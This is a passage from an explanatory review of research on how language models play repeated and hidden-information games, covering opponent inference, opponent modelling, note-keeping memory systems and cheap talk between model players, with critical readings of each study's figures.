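Sobotka and colleagues studied inference in the simple two-move games and in two games with hidden information. In their poker variant, three players each receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20, bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card still in play wins. In The Chameleon, a party game, every player except one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who doesn't know the word.

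The researchers compared two estimates of each hidden fact, one from a probe and one from the model's answer to a direct question. The probe was more accurate about the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The model's answer was more accurate only for the secret word, where the researchers had to use a different kind of probe. They conclude that models form more accurate beliefs than they report.

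That conclusion may be too generous to the models. In the two-move games, the probe learned from about 2,600 labeled games, while the model had to answer without that training and without reasoning in writing. The best estimate of a fixed strategy is close to the share of rounds in which the opponent has played A, so a probe can produce a good estimate if the hidden states contain that share. This shows that the information is available, but not that the model has made the estimate itself.

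Accuracy fell when the inference took more steps. In the easiest version, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, for example one that plays A with probability 0.28 and one that plays A with probability 0.63. Probes on the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If each type played differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy dropped below 65%. Accuracy was sometimes close to chance when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, because the model first had to work out how each type would play.

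Models also learned less from later rounds. Bayes' rule gives the correct change in belief after each move. If both types in the example are equally likely at first, one A lowers the probability of the first type to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.63) = 0.31, and a second A lowers it to 0.16. Sobotka and colleagues correlated the changes in the probe's estimates with the correct changes. The correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-move games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon.

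In Llama 3.1 70B, the changes were about the right size at first but then became too small, possibly because the model tracks the share of A moves rather than their number. Each new move changes the share less as the record grows, whereas under Bayes' rule the tenth A is as strong evidence as the first.

### Acting on a prediction

A good estimate of the opponent often had little effect on the models' moves. Sobotka and colleagues altered a model's hidden states to push it towards a different belief about its opponent, then checked whether its choices moved closer to those it made when that belief was true. In the two-move games, its choices did so in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For GPT-OSS-20B in poker, the result was no better than chance.

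Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more than altering their hidden states did, but it did not consistently earn them more points. The weak response to altered hidden states could mean that the models ignore their beliefs, or that the probe found a pattern they don't use. The lack of a consistent gain in points is harder to dismiss, because the prompt stated the belief in plain words. A model that has an estimate of the opponent's strategy still has to work out the best response.

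One cause of the bad choices was a bias toward the move listed first in the prompt. The models often gave that move, A, a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response, but they gave B much less when B was the best response. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias without removing it. In a prisoner's dilemma prompt that lists cooperation first, the same bias would look like a willingness to cooperate. Experimenters can check for it by swapping the order of the moves.

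These models had to reply with only a move in the two-move games and in poker, so the results may not hold for models that reason in writing before moving.

### Familiar games with new payoffs and labels

The best reply to an opponent depends on the payoffs, but a model trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma could repeat a standard strategy without taking the payoffs into account. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for this by changing the payoffs, the names of the moves, or both. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 1. The changed payoffs turn the game into a stag hunt, where each player gets 6 points if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator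 gets only 4. The new names for the moves are Stag and Hare.

The table shows the average points a model earned over 16 rounds against another instance of itself, with the study's plainest prompt. If both players always cooperate, each earns 64 points with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and 96 with the stag hunt payoffs. If both always defect, each earns 32 with either set of payoffs.

| Model | Dilemma payoffs, usual labels | Dilemma payoffs, Stag/Hare | Stag hunt payoffs, dilemma labels | Stag hunt payoffs, Stag/Hare |
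|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 | 96.0 |

The paper almost certainly swaps its results for the two versions with Stag and Hare labels, so the table above reverses the swap. The version that supposedly keeps the dilemma payoffs lists 96 points for both players, but under those payoffs two players cannot both average more than 64. The swap matters because the paper concludes from the swapped results that new labels alone make models slow to recognise simple opponents.

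The top three models cooperated in every round of all four versions, so their play did not change with the payoffs. Georgousis and colleagues nevertheless take these models' 96 points as a sign that they responded to the new payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on responded most clearly. It defected almost every time with the dilemma payoffs and cooperated much more in the stag hunt, where cooperation is an equilibrium.

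Mistral Large seems to have relied on the labels. With stag hunt payoffs, it earned 66.2 points when the moves had prisoner's dilemma names and the full 96 when they had their usual stag hunt names. Each figure comes from only five games, and the scores with prisoner's dilemma names varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20. Still, the difference is consistent with a model that coordinates well in a game it recognises and less well when the names don't match the payoffs.

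Mistral Large also did poorly against a very simple opponent, one that always defects. Each cooperative move against this opponent loses one point, and the best possible score is 32. Mistral Large scored 24.2 with the usual labels, so it cooperated in about 8 of the 16 rounds even though the record showed only defection. Most of the other models lost about two points or less.

The study also had models play an opponent that alternates between cooperation and defection. Always defecting earns 64 points against it, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking scored 63.4. Defection is the best response to either move, so a model can score this high without predicting anything. Georgousis and colleagues nevertheless credit high scores like this one to recognising the pattern.

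In rock-paper-scissors, Georgousis and colleagues made paper's win over rock worth 3 points instead of 1. The mix that no opponent can exploit is then 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors, even though a win with scissors is still worth only 1 point. Against that mix, rock loses 3 points to paper 20% of the time and wins 1 point from scissors 60% of the time, which averages zero. Paper and scissors also average zero.

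Many models kept playing the three signs about equally and scored close to zero. Playing them equally is a mistake, because an opponent who noticed could earn two thirds of a point per round by always playing paper. The scores alone don't show this mistake, since two players who both mix equally also average zero.

### Making the model write down a theory of its opponent

If models struggle to keep and use an estimate of their opponent, software can make them do both explicitly. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, structured opponent modelling. After each round, GPT-4o writes a short explanation of why the opponent may have made its move. A second prompt turns the explanation into a chain of causes, for example from the last result to what the opponent now expects, and then to its move. The software merges these chains into one diagram, counts how often each intermediate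 cause appears, and drops the rare ones.

To predict the next move, the model works through the diagram one step at a time. At each step, SOM gives it examples of its earlier reasoning about the same opponent, which are stored only if they led to a correct prediction. SOM creates this persistent memory with prompts alone, while other methods train a model to write it.

Cao and colleagues tested SOM in a version of the beauty contest where the target is 80% of the average. It won 53% of the time, averaged over seven kinds of opponent. The best baseline, which prompts the model to reason about its opponents' reasoning levels, won 45%, and GPT-4o without a special method won 8%. In an auction where players bid for water to stay alive, SOM survived for 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for the same baseline and 5.1 for plain GPT-4o.

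The researchers also added the parts of SOM one by one, against opponents that reason step by step.

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4% |
| With a fixed diagram | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate causes | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rare causes removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With stored examples (full SOM) | 25.3% | 61% |

The fixed diagram, which links what the model sees directly to the opponent's next move, improved prediction the most. Wins rose most with the intermediate causes, although these reduced the error by only 3.3 points. Only the closest guess wins this game, so a small gain in accuracy can lead to many more wins.

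The notes also helped other models. Llama 3 8B won 7% of its games when it reasoned step by step, and 31% when it used the diagram and examples that GPT-4o had built up against the same opponent.

SOM's advantage over the best baseline is moderate, and against plain GPT-4o the baseline won slightly more often, 84% of the time to SOM's 80%. SOM calls the model many times per round, so the extra computation may account for part of its gains. GPT-4o doesn't reason at length by default, and a model that does might benefit less from SOM.

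### Steering how an opponent learns

A player that can predict how its opponent will adapt could also try to influence that adaptation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small Gemma 2 models (2 billion parameters each) to do this. An ordinary learner is given only the last round. After each 20-round game, the training software adjusts the learner's weights to make moves that earned points more likely.

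The other player, the shaper, also gets a running tally of all outcomes over five games in a row. Training updates the shaper's weights only after the fifth game, so it rewards early moves that change how the opponent plays later. The table shows average points per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
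| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The shaper won nearly every point. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then reduced it further. In the stag hunt, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, but the shaper led its opponent to hunt the stag, which gave both players a higher payoff. An ordinary learner that received a summary of the current game could not do the same, so extra information alone does not explain the results.

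The opponents adapted because training changed their weights, not because they read a record. By the end of training in the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent was cooperating with a player that almost always defected, and its prompt included only one earlier round. The danger Garcia Segura and colleagues identify therefore applies mainly to models that keep training on their own interactions. A larger model with fixed weights and a full record would have a good chance of noticing the exploitation, but it would also have to act on what it noticed to avoid being exploited.

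## Does it matter how the past is written down?

The form of the record can greatly change how a model plays. In several experiments, models played better with a compact record or a short page of advice than with a full transcript, and in one game they played worse with a full history of earlier games than with no history. But the quality of the notes depends on the model that writes them, and the largest gains come from a model that researchers trained to write them.

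### Eighteen drivers and eight kinds of record

Goodyear and colleagues tested the format of the record in a traffic game in June 2025. Eighteen copies of GPT-4o each chose a route from the same start to the same destination, forty times in a row. The first version has two routes, each with two stretches. On one stretch, each driver loses 10 points for every driver using it, including itself. On the other, each driver loses a flat 210. When nine drivers take each route, everyone loses 10 × 9 + 210 = 300 points. Nobody can gain by switching, so an even split is the equilibrium.

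The second version adds a free bridge between the two routes, which lets a driver use both of the crowded stretches and avoid both flat charges. A driver loses at most 10 × 18 = 180 points on a crowded stretch, so taking the bridge saves at least 30 points whatever the others do. In equilibrium all eighteen drivers take it and each loses 360 points instead of 300, so taking the bridge is like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The effect of a new road leaving everyone worse off is known as Braess's paradox.

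Goodyear and colleagues varied three features of the history. It was either the full transcript, including the model's own earlier answers, or a summary that listed the rounds. It included either only the model's own past choices or also the number of drivers on each route. It showed either the model's payoffs or its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route in that round. The table shows how many of the eighteen drivers, on average, took the bridge.

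| What the history contains | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs, own choices only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret, own choices only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

Summaries, regret and own choices each brought play closer to the equilibrium of 18, whatever the other two features were. Participants in the laboratory experiment that Goodyear and colleagues copied averaged 14.82. Judging by the instructions, they probably saw payoffs and everyone's choices, as in the first row. In both formats in that row, GPT-4o took the bridge less often than they did.

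Regret has this effect because a driver on the bridge always has a regret of zero, while a driver on any other route always has a regret of at least 30. A list of regrets therefore nearly shows the model which route is best, whereas a model that sees payoffs has to work out what its payoff would have been on the other routes.

In the two-route game, full transcripts led to herding. Each route averaged about nine drivers, but in a typical round only about 15% of the drivers were on the emptier route. With summaries, the share was about 40%, closer to the equilibrium share of 50%. Goodyear and colleagues noticed that models with a transcript often considered only the round just played. If thirteen drivers take one route, the other looks better, but if nearly everyone chooses it in the next round, it becomes the crowded one.

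It isn't clear why the transcript is harmful. It is longer than the summary, but it also contains the model's earlier reasoning, including its mistakes. Laban and colleagues found that models hold on to their early answers in a conversation, which suggests that the reasoning is the cause. Testing a transcript that kept the results but left out the model's answers would have separated the two explanations.

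In the game with the bridge, the formats that brought GPT-4o's play closer to equilibrium, the study's measure of good play, also left the drivers with fewer points. Drivers start each round with 400 points. They keep 40 if they all take the bridge, which is the equilibrium, and 100 if they ignore it and split evenly.

Changing the layout of a record seems to matter much less than changing its content. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, showed four models the history of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as a table or in sentences, with or without statistics such as each player's cooperation rate. For GPT-5.2, the largest difference in cooperation between any two of these layouts was 6.2 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed no significant difference, although Gemini's gap of 13.8 points is large enough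 to justify more runs. Reformatting the description of the player's character had a far greater effect, up to 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. A ten-round history is short and easy to read in any layout, so these results may not hold for longer histories.

### Training a model to take notes

A summary of this kind lists what happened, but the player still has to decide what to do about it. Notes can include that decision. SOM, described in the previous section, produces notes on an opponent with prompts alone. For the MemoPilot system in *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write such notes.

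MemoPilot uses two models, a player whose weights never change and a writer. The player begins a series of games against one opponent without any notes. After the first game, the writer reads the log and produces a note, which the player reads before the second game. The writer then reads the log of the second game together with its old note, and replaces that note with a new one. In symbols,

m_t = G(e_t, m_{t−1}),

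where e_t is the log of game t, m_t is the note written after it, G is the writer, and m₀ is empty. The writer sees only the latest log, so any earlier observation that it fails to copy into the new note is lost.

Each note has three parts. The first analyses the last game. The second lists the opponent's suspected habits, each with its evidence and a label of "hypothesis", "verified" or "confirmed". The player sees only the third part, which gives instructions for the next game.

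Cai and colleagues base the training on the assumption that a good note leads to a good next game. They run sixteen copies of a series against the same opponent and score each note by the result of the next game, minus the average result of the sixteen copies at that point. If those games average 1 point and the game after one note earns 4, that note scores 3, and the training makes the writer more likely to produce such a note again. In poker, all sixteen copies receive the same cards, which removes much of the luck from the comparison.

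Cai and colleagues also tried crediting each note with the results of all later games. In poker, the trained writer then earned its player only 0.61 chips per game, compared with 2.03 when they credited each note with the result of the next game alone. They attribute the difference to luck in later games, which has little to do with the quality of an early note.

### Full history against notes

The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-14B as the player. A game of rock-paper-scissors has six rounds, and the score is the number of rounds won minus the number lost. A game of poker is two hands of limit Texas hold'em with the same cards, and the players swap seats for the second hand. The poker score is in chips. All scores are averages over five games in a row.

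| What the player gets from earlier games | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full history | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Notes by untrained Qwen2.5-14B | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Notes by Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.45 | −1.26 |
| Notes by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.64 | −0.78 |
| Notes by trained writer (MemoPilot) | 3.28 | 2.03 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the full history erased the player's small advantage over its opponents. In poker, the player lost slightly less with the full history than with no history. Cai and colleagues conclude that longer histories can hurt, but only the rock-paper-scissors result supports that.

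Notes did not reliably beat the full history either. Gemini's notes worked about as well as no notes in rock-paper-scissors, and slightly worse than the full history in poker. The trained writer started out as Qwen2.5-14B, whose notes scored 0.21 before training, so the gain to 3.28 comes from the training, not a larger model.

That average includes the first game, which the player always starts without a note. If it scores 0.43 there, as it does without memory, the other four games average about 4.0. When the series continued for five more games against the same opponent, the average rose to 5.22 out of a possible 6. The notes also helped Qwen3-235B, a much larger player that the writer had not trained with. With notes, it scored 3.27 in rock-paper-scissors, compared with 0.44 without memory and 0.03 with the full history.

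Differences between the studies may explain why the full history gave poor results here while Wang and colleagues' stronger models found patterns in long records. Those models had up to 300 rounds against each bot, whereas a full history here never held more than 24 rounds from earlier games. The models also differ, so the poor results here are not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.1 would do badly with such a history.

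### Why advice beats accurate information

Cai and colleagues also gave the player a description of the opponent's true strategy instead of a note. The player scored 0.75 in rock-paper-scissors, only slightly better than with neither, and still lost 0.48 chips per game in poker. Evidently, a player can have an exact description of its opponent's strategy and make little use of it.

One of the paper's opponents shows why. It opens with scissors, then plays whatever beats the other player's last move after a loss and otherwise repeats its own last move. A player who reads this description has to work out the right reply in every round. Rock beats the opening scissors, scissors beats the paper that follows, paper beats the rock after that, and the cycle starts again. A player given a note to repeat rock, scissors, paper would win all six rounds if the opponent followed its rule.

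Sobotka and colleagues wrote correct beliefs into their prompts, but these also helped little. The useful part of a note seems to be the reasoning that the player would otherwise have to do.

Advice from people helped the model less than the trained notes did. Experienced players read each opponent's strategy and wrote a plan against it, and with those plans the model scored 1.00 in rock-paper-scissors and 1.08 in poker. The human plans stayed fixed, while MemoPilot revised its notes after every game. The opponents are language models that may not follow their written strategies perfectly, and MemoPilot can adjust to their lapses because it sees the actual games.

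The trained notes still scored 3.12 in rock-paper-scissors and 1.65 in poker after DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote them in more natural English without changing the content. They therefore do not depend on a private code between the two models. The three-part structure also helps, but less than training does. In poker, a trained writer with no set structure scored 1.04, and an untrained writer with the structure scored −0.23.

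### When the opponent changes

All of MemoPilot's main opponents have fixed strategies that a player can exploit. No note could help against an opponent that mixes rock, paper and scissors unpredictably. The notes are also limited to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, which is enough for one opponent's habits but might not be for a longer or more complicated game.

Old notes can mislead the player when the opponent changes. In one test, the player met one opponent for five games and another for the next five, while the writer kept updating the same note. In rock-paper-scissors, the player scored 2.56 against the second opponent, compared with 3.28 when it met that opponent with no earlier notes. In poker, it scored 3.26 with the earlier notes and 2.03 without them. Part of the poker gain arises only because the player without earlier notes had no advice in its first game. But some poker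 advice probably carries over from one weak opponent to another, while a sequence of moves that beats one rock-paper-scissors rule may lose to the next.

The score falls further when the opponent changes more often. It fell to 1.21 when the poker opponent changed every two games, and was 1.25 when the opponent had its own notes, written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Both scores are still far better than the score without memory. Neither game rewards cooperation, so these results don't show whether notes would help two players keep cooperating. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues raised cooperation by filling most of the record with invented cooperative rounds, so a note mostly about old defections might well lower it.

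### When models summarise their own games

*S3Gym* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance Seed and other groups, compares raw logs with model-written summaries in seven games. A model plays 30 practice games, and after every three it plays three test games, usually under harder conditions. During practice it never sees its true score, but the log includes its own estimates of how many points each move will earn. In later games the model gets either the logs themselves or its own summary of what to repeat, what to avoid and what to try next.

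Neither format is better overall. The summary had the higher average test score in 27 of the 49 pairs of model and game, the raw log had the higher average in 19, and three pairs were tied. In Trust Evolution, a game of repeated trust against opponents with different strategies, GPT-4o's average rose from 8.2 with the log to 13.9 with the summary, and GPT-4.1's rose from 7.4 to 13.4. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 14.5 to 9.6, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 17.2 to 14.4. Each average covers only about 33 test games, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

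*S3Gym* explains the pattern by the type of game. Summaries should help when experience can be reduced to a few rules, and raw logs should help when the exact situation matters. This explanation is sensible, but it doesn't fit Trust Evolution very well. Lessons about how to treat a copycat or a constant cheat are easy to put into rules, but the summary lowered the average of four of the seven models. The two models that gained most from the summary, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are older and may have had more trouble using a long log.

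A model that misjudges its moves could also write a bad summary. In Trust Evolution, the models expected points from a move that earned none in 29% of cases, so their summaries may well have recommended poor moves. But across all seven games, models did not improve more in the next test after periods in which they judged their moves more accurately, so better judgement alone would probably not make the summaries reliable.

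### Keeping lessons about the game itself

MemoPilot's notes describe an opponent, but a model can also keep lessons about a game that apply to any opponent. *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects such lessons through self-play. The system starts with eight versions of a game's prompt. Each version plays 50 games against the same model with its default prompt, and the system keeps the versions that win reliably. The model then reviews some of the finished games and writes down what it learned, such as a clarification of the rules or a reason for a loss.

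These lessons go into a memory bank. The model adds a lesson if it is new and merges it with an existing one if the two are similar. If two lessons contradict each other, the model deletes both. Three quarters of the next versions of the prompt receive a sample from the bank, and some games restart from rare positions in earlier games. After five cycles, or 2,000 games, the system outputs the best prompt.

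Xie and colleagues tested the results against three other models in two negotiation games, two card games and a board game. GPT-4o-mini's average win rate rose from 25.1% to 49.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 20.9% to 44.3% (45.0% in the conference version of *MEMO*).

The results also became more consistent. Xie and colleagues ran the whole process three times and divided the standard deviation between runs by the average win rate. For GPT-4o-mini, this ratio fell from 44.9% with the default prompt to 6.4%. Doubling the win rate would halve the ratio even if the spread stayed the same, so the drop overstates the gain in consistency, but the higher win rate can't explain all of the drop. Three runs are also very few for estimating a spread.

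The memory bank's own contribution is harder to judge. In three of the games, Xie and colleagues added the parts of the system to GPT-4o-mini separately.

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 23.8% |
| Tournament between prompts | 27.1% |
| Memory bank | 34.2% |
| Tournament and replay of rare positions | 41.6% |
| Tournament and memory bank | 48.1% |
| All three | 50.2% |

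The researchers call memory the dominant mechanism. But tournament and replay together did better than the memory bank alone, and adding memory to them raised the win rate by only 8.6 points. Nearly all of the gain from memory alone came from Briscola, an Italian card game, where GPT-4o-mini went from winning 0.3% of its games to 26.3%. A prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning raised its win rate there to 30.4%. The default player was probably failing at something basic in Briscola, and the lessons in memory may have fixed that without teaching it much strategy.

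The way lessons carry over between games supports this reading. Lessons from the board game SimpleTak raised GPT-4o-mini's win rate in a small poker game by 25.9 points, while lessons from the poker game raised it by 18.1. The SimpleTak lessons couldn't have taught the model when to bluff, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the lessons improve general skills such as formatting moves correctly and planning a few steps ahead.

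Some lessons hurt play outside the setting they came from. Lessons from Briscola lowered the win rate in SimpleTak by 7.1 points. Lessons collected by GPT-4o-mini helped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in all three games tested, but Grok 4 Fast, a stronger player, did worse with them in the two card games, where it already did well.

The main alternative to keeping lessons as text is to train the model's weights by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for winning. In Xie and colleagues' final conference results for Qwen2.5-7B, both approaches averaged a 45.0% win rate, but reinforcement learning needed 38,000 games instead of 2,000, and its results varied far more between runs. Reinforcement learning did better in SimpleTak, where both players see the whole board, with 47.3% against 36.9%. It was also well ahead in Briscola, which has hidden information.

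### Looking up old moves

A model can look up what happened in similar situations instead of reading lessons. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) describes an early example, EpicStar, which plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. The system dates from a 2025 workshop and uses models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. It finds the stored moments most like the current one and reuses their actions, while the language model occasionally proposes others. With GPT-4 Turbo, it won 75% of its games against a mid-level computer opponent, compared with 60% for an earlier method. The stored moments came from five wins by a rule-based program, so EpicStar was copying a competent player rather than learning from its own experience.

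In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had a model build its memory from its own games. They first tested nine models without memory. The strongest three, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, made no mistakes in Nim, a game of removing objects from piles, and few in tic-tac-toe. But each lost all ten of its Connect Four games to a search program of moderate strength, usually early on.

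The memory experiment used only tic-tac-toe and a small model, GPT-5 nano, against an opponent that never makes a mistake, so the best possible result is a draw. The simplest memory stores each position with the move played and the result of the game, and retrieves similar positions later. The result is a misleading label for individual moves, because every move in a lost game counts as bad, even if only the last one was a blunder. Rada and Lisý therefore had the model review each finished game and rate its moves one by one. After every 20 games, the model also condensed these reviews into a short list of general rules.

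With stored moves alone, GPT-5 nano drew 81.8% of its games. Rating each move raised this only to 82.6%, and adding the rules raised it to 86.8%. Most of the improvement came from the rules, although their effect was small and only just statistically significant. With an earlier memory method that Rada and Lisý reused almost unchanged, the model drew no games, mostly because its answers were not in the format the game software required.

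Rules should have a larger advantage over stored moves in Connect Four, which has so many positions that a player will rarely meet the same one twice. Rada and Lisý did not test the memory on this game, although the strongest models had the most to learn in it.

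## Does talking to the opponent help?

Messages between the players make small language models play much more steadily, and they help honest players return to cooperation after a defection. They also help deceivers, especially in games where the others cannot exclude a cheat from what the group produces. Whether messages raise cooperation overall depends on the model, the game and each player's goals. These messages are cheap talk between the players, unlike the adviser chat in CHBench.

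### Why free messages can inform or be ignored

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver has to guess it. The receiver wants an exact guess, but the sender wants a guess that is 0.1 too high. The receiver can't trust an exact report, because the sender would inflate it. It can trust a report of "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for numbers above, and it then guesses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either report. If the sender wants the guess to be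 too high by b, the boundary lies at

1/2 − 2b.

The "low" range shrinks as the two players' interests diverge, and it vanishes when b reaches 0.25. Beyond that point, the sender's messages cannot inform the receiver.

Talk can also fail when interests match. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which messages carry no information. The sender has no reason to make messages informative if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver has no reason to heed uninformative messages. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as rock-paper-scissors, this is the only equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient results and the view that nobody should ever believe it.

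In the games that language models play, both players know the payoffs but not what the other intends to do. A promise to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma is uninformative because a player who plans to defect would make it too, since he earns 5 points instead of 1 if the other believes him. In the stag hunt from the first section, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever his partner does, so he gains nothing by lying about it. But a small change in payoffs can make the same promise less credible. If a hare is worth 3 only when the partner goes for the stag, and 1 when both hunt hares, a hare hunter gains by promising to hunt the stag.

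Talk has more uses in a repeated game than in a single round. Mutual defection and lasting cooperation can both be equilibria of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) explain in *Playing Against the Machine* that which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. Players can shape those expectations through messages. They can also announce a rule for the whole game, such as tit-for-tat, which the opponent would otherwise have to infer from several rounds of play.

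### Steadier moves

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured how often language models change their moves with and without messages. They had four small open-weight models each play a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, the stag hunt and Harmony, a game in which cooperation is the best response to either move. They described each game in six ways, for example as a business deal or a matter between friends. For each combination of model, game and description, they ran 100 ten-round matches with messages and 100 without, for 19,200 in total. In the matches with messages, each player wrote one sentence before every round and saw the other's only after both had written.

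The switching rate is the share of rounds, from the second on, in which a player's move differs from its previous one:

S = (number of changes) / (number of rounds − 1).

A player who makes the moves A A A B B A A A A A changes twice in nine opportunities, a rate of 22%. If a player chose A with the same probability p in every round, independently of the past, its expected rate would be 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A higher rate means the player systematically avoids repeating its last move.

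Messages cut the average switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. In the 96 combinations of model, game and description, the rate fell significantly in 71 and rose significantly in 5. All five increases came from Gemma or Falcon in games with a social or team description. The table shows each model's average switching rate over the four games and its average payoff per round in the prisoner's dilemma.

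| Model | Switching, no messages | Switching, messages | Payoff, no messages | Payoff, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 1.98 | 2.87 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 2.17 | 2.63 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 2.61 | 2.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 2.58 | 2.72 |

Qwen and Granite account for most of the result. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen players and 83.2% of Granite players changed their move in every round. Messages significantly lowered the rate in all 48 combinations with these two models, but in only 23 of the 48 with Falcon and Gemma. For Falcon and Gemma alone, the average fell from about 34% to 23%, a much smaller effect than the headline figure.

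The alternation does not look like strategy. In Harmony, where switching from cooperation to defection always loses points, both Qwen players alternated perfectly in 591 of 600 games. In 73% of those games they made the same move each round, both cooperating and then both defecting. Two tit-for-tat players could not produce this pattern, because they would repeat their opening move all game if it was the same and swap moves every round if it was different. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid repeating the move they gave last. If so, the messages disrupted a pattern in how these models continue text, and writing the record differently might have done the same, but the experiment did not vary the form of the record.

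Payoffs rose as play became steadier, by an average of 0.40 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma and 1.04 in Harmony. Most of the gain also came from players no longer alternating. In Harmony, two players who switch between cooperating and defecting in step average 2.5 points a round, earning 5 in one round and 0 in the next, while constant cooperation earns 5 every round. Qwen's payoff in Harmony rose from 2.37 to 4.68. In the stag hunt and Harmony, where Falcon and Gemma already cooperated in more than 85% of rounds without messages, their payoffs rose by 0.15 points or less.

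In this experiment, players with low switching rates did better because they were usually cooperating. A low rate is not good in itself, since a player that always defects has a rate of zero, and a player has to switch to respond to a change in its opponent's behaviour.

### Is it the message or just the text?

Any extra text before a move might steady a model, whatever it is about. To check, Lorè and colleagues took finished games with messages, replaced only the latest message, and recorded the probability that the model would then choose A. If that probability is p in one round and q in the next, the chance that the two moves differ is

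p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

For example, if p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the expected switching rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The unrelated text in the test consisted of plain facts, such as the colour of the sky. The table shows how many percentage points each text lowered the expected switching rate by, compared with deleting the latest message. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Latest text in the prompt | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
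|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Only Qwen clearly responded more to the real message than to the plain unrelated text. For Falcon, an unrelated remark about the sky had as much effect as a real message. Labelling the unrelated text as the partner's message made every model's play less steady, so the models did respond differently to sensible and pointless messages.

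Granite's results are the most puzzling. Messages cut its switching rate by 73.5 points over whole games, yet the latest message had almost no effect. The replayed records may explain this, since they came from games with messages, where Granite had already stopped alternating. Once a record shows the same move round after round, a model can continue that pattern without a new message. The early messages might therefore have caused most of the drop in switching.

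Lorè and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Qwen and Falcon. They compared the models' hidden states after messages about mutual benefit with those after messages about the sender's own score. The average difference between the two gives a direction, d, in the space of hidden states. They then removed whatever part of each hidden state h lay along that direction before every move in new prisoner's dilemma games with messages:

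h′ = h − (h · d)d.

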